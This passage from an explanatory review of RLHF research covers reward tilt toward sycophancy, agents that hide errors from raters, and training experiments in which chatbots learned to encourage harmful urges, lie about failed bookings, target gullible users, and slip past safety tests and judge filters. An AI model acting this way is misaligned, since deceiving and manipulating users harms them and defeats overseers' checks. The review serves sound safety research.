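| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 | −11 | 20 |

At horizon 1 the system cannot yet change the person. From horizon 2 to 5 it can, but does not have time to recover the cost. Influence is optimal from horizon 6 to 15, with its largest lead, 14 points, at horizons 10 and 11. From horizon 16 onwards, the declining rewards make it a bad bargain. (A summary table in the paper gives the reward as 10 − t, which would narrow the range to horizons 7 to 12, with ties at 6 and 13. The totals here use the formula from the paper's worked calculation.)

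So a developer would create the incentive by lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10, then remove it by going on to 20. This does not contradict the theorem, because the influenced person's scores keep falling and influence does not raise their long-run average.

Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. Influence yields a reward of 1 at every step, while inaction yields a small reward at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. The two long-run averages are equal, so the theorem does not apply here either. Carroll and colleagues consider such cases very unlikely in practice.

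### Later ratings and longer conversations in language models

Two training studies bear on these effects, although neither measures influence on people across a range of horizons.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what changes when raters learn the consequences of a model's advice before they judge it. They simulated a shop in which a chatbot knew the products' features and the customers, played by another language model, had to ask about them. They trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after customers had found out more about what they had bought. Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to customers fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it.

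The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two versions. They measured benefit as −1 for a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
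| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings but different later ones. This is good evidence that an objective that stops at the end of a conversation can miss serious damage. However, Liang and colleagues changed when the rating happened, not how many replies the training optimised together. The damage also came from false beliefs about products, so the study provides little evidence about lasting changes in what people want.

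In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. In one run, the counselling model wrote a single reply to an existing conversation. In another, it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was their average score.

Training on longer conversations gave much the same result as training on single replies. In both runs, the reward kept rising, while the score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health support, rose and then fell. Some of the same patterns also appeared in the replies, such as several questions at once. There was some reason to expect the longer conversations to help. In the single-reply run, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and a reward model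 with access to the policy's previous replies might penalise such repetition.

Baldo and colleagues measured the quality of replies, not their effect on patients. But their result supports the point about clickbait, since a longer horizon discourages a bad habit only if the reward reflects the harm. The one- and two-turn conversations of Williams and colleagues are closer to a test of influence, because the simulated user who gives the ratings also has a state that can change.

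### How retraining can restore a long horizon

A system that chooses one step at a time can still end up optimising long-term outcomes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's 2016 recommender system, which aimed to maximise how long a user would watch during a session. Such a system predicts the session's watch time for each candidate video and picks the video with the highest prediction, but that watch time also depends on the system's later recommendations.

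Each time the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest version, the predictions reflect how that version behaves later in the session. The next version then picks the best action given that behaviour. Repeating these two steps is a standard reinforcement learning method called policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that maximises the long-term measure.

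Suppose, for example, that an app predicts Bob's total score over the rest of a three-step session and takes the action with the higher prediction.

- Version 1 does nothing, apart from occasional random trials. If it shows natural Bob the content once and then stops, it earns −100 − 100 + 10 = −190, against 30 for doing nothing throughout. But the trials also reveal that, once Bob is influenced, showing him more content scores better than stopping.
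- Version 2 therefore leaves natural Bob alone but keeps showing the content to influenced Bob. When a random trial now shows natural Bob the content at the first step, version 2 continues, and the session earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.
- Version 3 learns from this data that showing the content first earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. It converts Bob.

Each version takes the action with the best prediction and does not plan ahead. The foresight comes from retraining. Carroll and colleagues note that, in practice, long-term predictions are hard to make accurately, users and content keep changing, and services filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had yet studied how much these obstacles limit the effect.

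### Hidden incentives and selection between models

Carroll and colleagues' argument requires a long-term measure such as watch time. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selecting between models can have a similar effect even when each model learns only from its immediate reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour, such as a change in the interests of a news app's users. A system has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the system would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

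They tested this with a game in which a learner's reward depends on its current move and its previous one.

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last time | −1 | −½ |

Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a whole point at the next step, so a learner that always defects averages −½, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. A myopic learner should still defect because it ignores the next step, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

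Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The learning rule was still myopic, but many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher rewards when they were compared, so the training copied them more often.

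One myopic algorithm, which estimated the average reward of each move, sometimes failed without any selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, it mostly received rewards of 0 for cooperating twice in a row and −½ for defecting twice in a row, which made cooperation look better than it was at any single step.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender system. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had built the influence into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can amplify influence, not that real recommender systems do so. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's changes to its users would benefit another learner. This largely worked in the simple tests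 but not in the news simulation.

Hiding an incentive to change people also leaves them free to change in response to good arguments or evidence, as Krueger and colleagues point out. It therefore avoids the lock-in that initial reward can cause by giving a system an incentive to keep people as they are.

### When retraining would matter for chat assistants

Collecting new ratings and training again does not by itself lengthen a chat assistant's horizon. If each heart or thumbs-up counts only towards the reply that received it, a hundred rounds of retraining will still optimise immediate approval. For retraining to create a hidden long horizon, several conditions would have to hold:

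- Training would have to credit a reply with what happens later, for instance by rewarding retention, which Han and colleagues mention as a possible target. Alternatively, a developer could repeatedly keep whichever version brings most users back, which would resemble population-based training.
- The influence would have to last until that later measurement, and the people it affected would have to keep using the assistant.
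- Some replies would have to use the tactic, so that the data could reveal its delayed benefit. The conversation or stored memories would also have to show roughly what state the user was in.
- Developers would have to retrain on data from recent versions. The later gain would have to stand out from the noise in users' behaviour, and outweigh the KL penalty and other rewards, such as those for safety.

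A weaker feedback loop can arise even when training uses only immediate ratings. If an assistant's flattery makes users fonder of flattery, they will rate it higher in the next round, and the next version will flatter more. Training adapts the assistant to the change in its users without rewarding it for causing that change, much as a myopic system keeps showing the content to Bob after he has been influenced.

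A habit that grows with each round of retraining does not prove that the model is changing what people prefer. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that a model's own outputs can skew the preference data that later trains it, even when people's preferences stay the same. A randomised comparison of users and non-users over several months could distinguish skewed data from a real change in preferences.

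## How rater bias enters the reward model and grows in training

Biased ratings can make a model more sycophantic even if the raters' preferences never change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this happens. It compares responses that endorse a false belief the user has stated or implied with responses that correct it. A bias in raters' choices can pass into the reward model, and from there into the policy.

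### What training does with a biased reward

Let k, the optimisation strength, be one divided by the penalty weight β. The RLHF objective is then

E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/k) · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the best policy, as before, reweights the reference policy by reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(k·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of e^(k·r(x, y)) over the reference policy's responses, and it makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove that no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

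r(x, y) = (1/k) · [log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + log Z(x)]

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/k) · log Z(x) − (1/k) · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term, because Z depends only on the reward and the reference policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy.

Now let A(x, y) be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under π*, the probability of agreement is the reference policy's average of A · e^(k·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the reference policy's own probability of agreement gives the covariance theorem:

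P*(agree) − P_ref(agree) = Cov_ref(A, e^(k·r)) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average weight, e^(k·r), than correcting ones. Training increases agreement in exactly those cases. The theorem also holds when A marks any other behaviour, such as flattery.

Suppose the reference policy endorses a user's mistake with probability 0.4. Every agreeing response scores 1, every correcting response scores 0, and k is 1. Agreeing responses then have a weight of e, or 2.718, and correcting responses a weight of 1. The new probability of agreement is

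0.4 × 2.718 / (0.4 × 2.718 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.087 / 1.687 ≈ 0.64

With the same reward model, agreement would reach 0.83 at k = 2 and 0.93 at k = 3.

The change also depends on p, the reference policy's probability of agreement. It is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to its maximum when p is 0.4. If p were 0.01, the same training at k = 1 would raise agreement only to 0.027. A policy that almost always gives the correct answer, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

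When k is small, e^(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, and the change in agreement is approximately

k · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of correcting responses)

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt. Under weak optimisation, its sign determines whether agreement rises or falls, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition. In the example, the approximation works well at k = 1, where it gives an increase of 0.24, but fails at k = 3, where it gives an increase of 0.72 and pushes the probability above 1.

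Under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring responses can matter more than average scores. Suppose agreeing responses always score 1, while 90% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so the tilt favours agreement. Starting from 0.4, agreement rises to 0.41 at k = 0.2 but falls to 0.10 at k = 1. Agreement can also rise under a reward model that prefers corrections on average, if a few agreeing responses score extremely well.

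Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, with the change in agreement equal to N · Cov_ref(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. The change depends only on how the responses rank, not on how far apart their scores are. In the example with p = 0.4, best-of-N returns a correction only if all N responses are corrections, so the probability of agreement is 1 − 0.6^N, which is 0.64 for N = 2 and 0.87 for N = 4. These probabilities would be the same if agreeing responses scored only a hundredth of a point higher, whereas RLHF at k = 1 would then raise the probability of agreement only from 0.400 to 0.402.

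### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Optimisation amplifies a tilt but does not create one, so the tilt has to come from the reward model's training data. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one (mixed pairs) can raise one group's scores relative to the other's. Shapira and colleagues summarise these comparisons in a mixed-pair bias statistic. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in a given pair, then

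B(x) = average of log[P / (1 − P)] over mixed pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, log[P / (1 − P)] is the difference between the two responses' scores. So the reward tilt equals B if raters' choices fit the formula and there is enough data. The advantage of 1 in the example corresponds to raters who prefer agreement 73% of the time in every mixed pair.

It might seem that a tilt towards agreement needs only a majority of raters who prefer it. But B averages log-odds, not votes, and a rare, lopsided defeat can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are pleasant half-truths, which raters prefer to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something plainly dangerous, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons, but

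B = 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

Weak optimisation on these ratings would make the policy less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity. By the same arithmetic, raters who usually prefer corrections can still produce a tilt towards agreement if they strongly dislike a few of them, such as rude ones.

Real choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so B and the tilt can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward model tilts towards correction by 0.07. They also prove that the tilt must be positive if B is greater than ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, a B above 0.22 guarantees a positive tilt, which corresponds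 to raters preferring agreement more than about 56% of the time.

### Reward tilt in public reward models

To find out how common tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the one the model gave. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user. They then scored all 128 using public reward models that had about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

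The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but they favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40%. This share was similar across the models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

The researchers next sorted the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to a different model. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less so on prompts with a negative one. Some difference of this kind was likely, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the responses. Still, the result shows that a tilt measured on responses written to instructions carries over to responses that another model writes freely.

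The figure of 30 to 40% is less certain. The instruction to agree may also have made responses warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have favoured this style. Some prompts also contain no false belief. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed prompt types the user suggests the correct answer. If such prompts count towards the figure, part of the tilt is harmless.

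### Whether raters reward false agreement

A biased reward model does not prove that raters prefer false agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined human choices directly in three public datasets. An AI grader judged how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

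| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters often rewarded agreement with correct claims, as a developer would want. These figures weaken the idea that raters generally like flattery, though the result for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is a clear exception. The figures also count wins and losses rather than measure log-odds, so they do not establish whether the tilt is positive or negative.

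A reward model could learn to favour agreement with false claims even if no rater ever preferred such agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. The theory of Shapira and colleagues leaves this out because it assumes unlimited data and treats each prompt separately, whereas a real reward model has limited data and has to generalise from one prompt to another.

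Bhattacharjee and colleagues also followed a bias through training, using an AI judge. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, and had a language model write a grading rubric for each. Their prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model on these rubrics and others on rubrics for the opposite values.

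| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 |

Only the rubrics differed, so this is good evidence that training can amplify a bias in the reward. But the effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

Some sycophancy is present before preference training begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five open families. Every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept the answer, but models that had gone through supervised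 fine-tuning gave it up far more often, before any preference training.

Direct preference optimisation then made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to the objection, but made OLMo 2 more likely to. In terms of the covariance theorem, the preference data favoured holding firm for Tülu 3 and giving in for OLMo 2. RLHF therefore does not always increase sycophancy, and a sycophantic assistant may have become so at another stage of training.

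### When raters wrote the prompt themselves

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might reward agreement with a false belief. The agreeing answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows the belief is false, or the rater may share the belief. People who put a misconception into a prompt usually believe it, so if shared beliefs matter much, they should be more biased than independent raters when rating the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts (author-coupled labelling) than when independent raters do.

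The closest thing to a test is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets. Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users, had by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. The preference was much weaker in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the user and did not necessarily believe the claims they made. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in subjects, instructions and raters, and the researchers did not train models on the ratings.

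Researchers could test this directly by asking people to write questions about checkable facts and include their own guesses. Each writer and an independent rater would then compare the same agreeing and correcting responses, and the researchers would train one reward model on the writers' ratings and another on the independent raters'. If the conjecture is right, the model trained on the writers' ratings will have the larger tilt.

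Careless clicking could hide the effect. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have less incentive than hired annotators to label correctly and may choose at random. If half of users' clicks were random, a true preference of 73% for agreement would look like 62%, and B would fall from 1 to 0.47. The paper proposes keeping only the labels of attentive users, identified by how often they prefer the more capable of two models.

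Independent raters, by contrast, may not know what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. In a very small sample in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), two people agreed on the better response for 94% of ordinary prompts but only 40% of prompts personalised to a particular user. Independent labelling may therefore reduce bias on factual questions but lose useful information on personal ones.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

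Raters can also reward a bad result because they did not see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled a rater who sees only part of an AI agent's work, such as a log file. Let G(s) be the value that the rater would place on the full course of events s, and let o(s) be what the rater sees of it. The rater has to guess what happened, with probability q(s′ | o) for each possible course of events s′. Standard RLHF then learns

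G_obs(s) = Σ q(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over all s′

and trains the agent to look good by this measure.

In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. Success is worth 10 points and failure costs 5. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages. A hidden failure costs the rater 6 points, because the rater dislikes not knowing about it. (Lang and colleagues leave this extra penalty variable; here it is 1.)

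If only the driver appears in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely gives the log 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, compared with −4 for a visible failure. The agent therefore scores 2 points higher by hiding the failure, even though the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that it did.

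The table gives the average values for this rater and for a more suspicious one, who thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely. The second agent also has a harder installation.

| | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true value | Rated value | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true value | Rated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
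| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the less suspicious rater, the best policy is to install CUDA openly, but RLHF favours hiding the errors. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent scores higher by making the rater overestimate its work. The agent gains from hiding a failure whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/6, or about 83%.

A more suspicious rater causes a different problem. The second agent should stop after the driver, because the installation will probably fail. But this rater takes stopping as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF favours attempting the installation and showing any errors. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up real value to avoid looking worse than one is. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and the policies RLHF favours most are not truly the best,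 RLHF must produce at least one of these two faults.

In simulations, ordinary RLHF produced the policies predicted in the table. When Lang and colleagues then included the rater's beliefs in the reward learning, the second agent stopped after installing the driver, but the first still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the command that hides errors, so the ratings cannot show what the rater thinks of each.

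### A fixed preference or a changed one

Lang and colleagues explicitly assume that the rater's reward function is fixed, and Shapira and colleagues also treat raters' preferences as given. Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function change with their cognitive state, which includes their beliefs, and this allows a different description of the same events. If the reward function is fixed, the rater has always disliked failed installations and misjudges this one, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' model, reading the log puts the rater in a state whose reward function scores the work highly.

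Ratings of single responses cannot show which of these accounts is correct. R_θ(y)(x, y) is the score a rater gives after reading response y to prompt x, and a fixed function u(x, y) can be defined to equal that score for every prompt and response. A rater with unchanging preferences u would give the same ratings, so training would produce the same policy.

Re-rating with full information would expose mistakes, such as a high score for a response with a hidden error. But it probably would not distinguish a rater who always liked agreement from one whose preferences the assistant has changed. Telling them apart requires a record of what they preferred beforehand. Researchers could randomly assign people to an agreeable or a neutral assistant and measure B on the same response pairs before and after several weeks of use. If the agreeable assistant changes preferences, B should end up higher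 in its group.

The same mathematics shows how sycophancy can grow over rounds of retraining even if the raters don't change. If a developer keeps retraining on the same biased reward, using the latest version as the reference policy each time, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor. In the example, agreement would rise from 0.40 to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three.

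Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to an AI system's influence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response 74% of the time when their original preference was strong, but only 59% when it was slight. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions can alter what annotators reward. If conditions affect many annotators in the same way, collecting more ratings will not average out the error.

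Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority judgment on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Before-and-after studies therefore need a comparison group, because researchers may otherwise mistake ordinary instability in people's answers for influence.

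Some evidence suggests that agreeable assistants change people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people that comes closer to measuring a lasting preference. Participants generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family rather than from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic assistant than with a neutral one. The shift was related to feeling understood, not to greater certainty, which suggests that more than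 factual beliefs changed. But neither result shows that people later rated agreeable replies more highly, which is the change that would feed back into training.

For standard RLHF with outside annotators, the fixed account is simpler and makes predictions that researchers have begun to confirm. Hidden errors, like sycophancy, are therefore weak evidence that RLHF rewards an AI system for changing what people want. The dynamic account is needed when an assistant's earlier replies alter how a user rates its later ones, and training counts both. The difference also affects remedies, because better-informed raters would correct a misjudged installation, but a user whose preferences have changed might still approve when fully informed.

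## Training experiments in which models learned to manipulate raters

Researchers can test whether training selects replies for their effect on raters by running the whole cycle of replies, ratings and retraining themselves. Two groups published such experiments in 2024. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, so the researchers could decide what each user would reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed real people their trained models' answers.

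Neither study establishes, with real people, all four links between a reward and manipulation: that the output changes raters, that this change raises the reward, that training selects for output that causes the change, and that informed raters would reject this influence.

### Thumbs-up training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot replied to new simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and predicted how they would rate each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini took over this role for advice about risky actions, where Llama was not realistic enough. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and started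 the next round with the new version. They continued until the ratings levelled off, then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably choose that one.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations across four settings, so the chatbot never got the same situation twice.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
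|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, drinking or violence | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | A conversation without errors (the booking tool has failed, but the user cannot see this) | To claim that the booking had worked, to talk the user out of it, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | Later replies, after a good experience with a risky action | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
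| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to monitor the inventory so nobody would notice.

The original model rarely gave harmful replies, except in some conversations about risky actions. The training method could only reinforce replies the chatbot happened to produce, and had no special way to search for harmful ones. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became significantly more harmful under the same training, so the result is not limited to one small model. In preliminary runs, a different algorithm that trained only on the best conversations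 gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

All four settings show that training on ratings can produce harmful behaviour, but only two involve a change in the user. In therapy talk and political questions, a fixed instruction determines what the simulated user likes, and the chatbot learns to provide that. This is sycophancy, which doesn't require influencing the user's preferences. In booking assistance, the chatbot raises its rating by giving the user a false belief, though a real traveller would surely withdraw that rating after discovering the truth.

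Action advice comes closest to a dynamic-reward process, because the chatbot's advice affects later ratings. It is less clear that the user would object, because everyone in the simulation who takes the risk enjoys it. Williams and colleagues call their findings "feedback gaming". They avoid the older term "feedback tampering", which they think suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as to someone's values.

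The set-up also contributed to the booking result. The chatbot's instructions stated that users could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. An assistant without this hint might take longer to learn that lying is rewarded.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues mixed "gameable" users, who rewarded encouragement, with users who rewarded honest advice. The chatbot received notes describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

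Having few gameable users does little to stop a model from learning to manipulate them. For example, suppose these users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 7.

| Who gets encouragement | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.94 |
| Everybody | 2.14 |
| Gameable users only | 7.04 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.1, which a company might not notice in its satisfaction figures. But under the standard RLHF objective, the best response to a prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, not on how common the prompt is. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of encouraging a gameable user by e^5, or about 148, whether such users make up 2% of the population or half of it. The objective in this experiment differs in its details, but it also lets a model learn different responses to different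 kinds of user. If gameable users are rare, the main effect is that the model has fewer examples from which to learn the difference.

The chatbot could also learn to target gameable users without being told they were gullible. Williams and colleagues tried other cues in further runs, in which half the users were gameable. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, with gameable users preferring red and the others blue. The chatbot learned to encourage people whose notes mentioned, for example, a lucky red armband. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had made the original model more careful.

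In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. With the example scores above, a chatbot that knows nothing about a user gains from encouragement only if more than half of users are gameable. Harmful replies to users who aren't gameable should therefore become less common as the share of gameable users falls, as Williams and colleagues also expect.

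The colour experiment gives the best evidence that training selected the tactic for its effect on ratings. Nothing in ordinary text links liking red with wanting to be encouraged to gamble, so the chatbot must have learned the link from the ratings. The experiment also resembles training two copies of a model with different raters, except that one model learned both behaviours.

### Standard tests and written reasoning

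Williams and colleagues tried three standard public tests that developers might use to catch such a model before releasing it. Two test for sycophancy, measuring whether a model changes its answer to a factual question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a piece of work more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third tests for toxicity in how the model completes unfinished sentences.

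Training often left these scores almost unchanged, even when every user had been gameable. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. The test prompts did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the harmful behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can later trigger, although here there was no attacker.

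The harmful behaviour also appeared in situations not used in training. For instance, a chatbot trained on action advice also lied about failed bookings. The tests still missed the behaviour because they covered the wrong situations. A developer would be more likely to find it by inspecting conversations like those in the training data, which outside testers usually cannot do.

The researchers also asked a therapy chatbot, trained with users of whom 10% were gameable, to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. In its reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even if that meant misreading the facts. According to the notes in one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, yet only one of 20 responses advised against taking it.

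Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its reply, so it is not firm evidence of intent, even in the rare cases where the chatbot wrote that it wanted control over the user. The chatbot's instructions were also to keep questioning its goals until it reached the root of its motivation, which may have led it to invent motives.

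*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports motivated reasoning in five further tasks. The motivated reasoning arose when a model's goals during testing conflicted with what training had rewarded, even though training did not directly reward or penalize the written reasoning. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of manipulation may therefore find a sincere-looking explanation of why the model's advice is kind.

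### Safety data, filters and longer conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while preventing the harm. They first mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations very little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded the model was safer. The safety data taught the chatbot how to behave in general, but the ratings still rewarded it for encouraging a particular kind of user.

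They then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

- a simple instruction to identify harmful replies
- a long list of principles
- a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off
- the simple instruction again, but with the rejected conversations used as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and none worked well everywhere.

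The filters failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed the most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance and action advice, the judge missed many of the subtler tactics.

Filtering stopped the booking chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned a worry about monkeys at the temples. When the flight search failed, the chatbot wrote a plan to suggest other dates or destinations where the user might meet fewer monkeys. The judge could see the error, and its instructions listed hiding errors from users as an example of deception, but it often let such replies through.

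Selection by ratings would be expected to produce this shift. The filter removed one way to avoid a bad rating, and training then favoured another that the filter did not recognise. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger judge would probably catch the monkeys, but training would still reward whatever that judge missed.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They blame their training method, which they think was too weak for long conversations. The result is therefore not evidence for or against Carroll and colleagues' argument that longer horizons make more kinds of influence possible. The harm in this study comes from conversations of one or two steps.

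### Whether the simulated users decided the result

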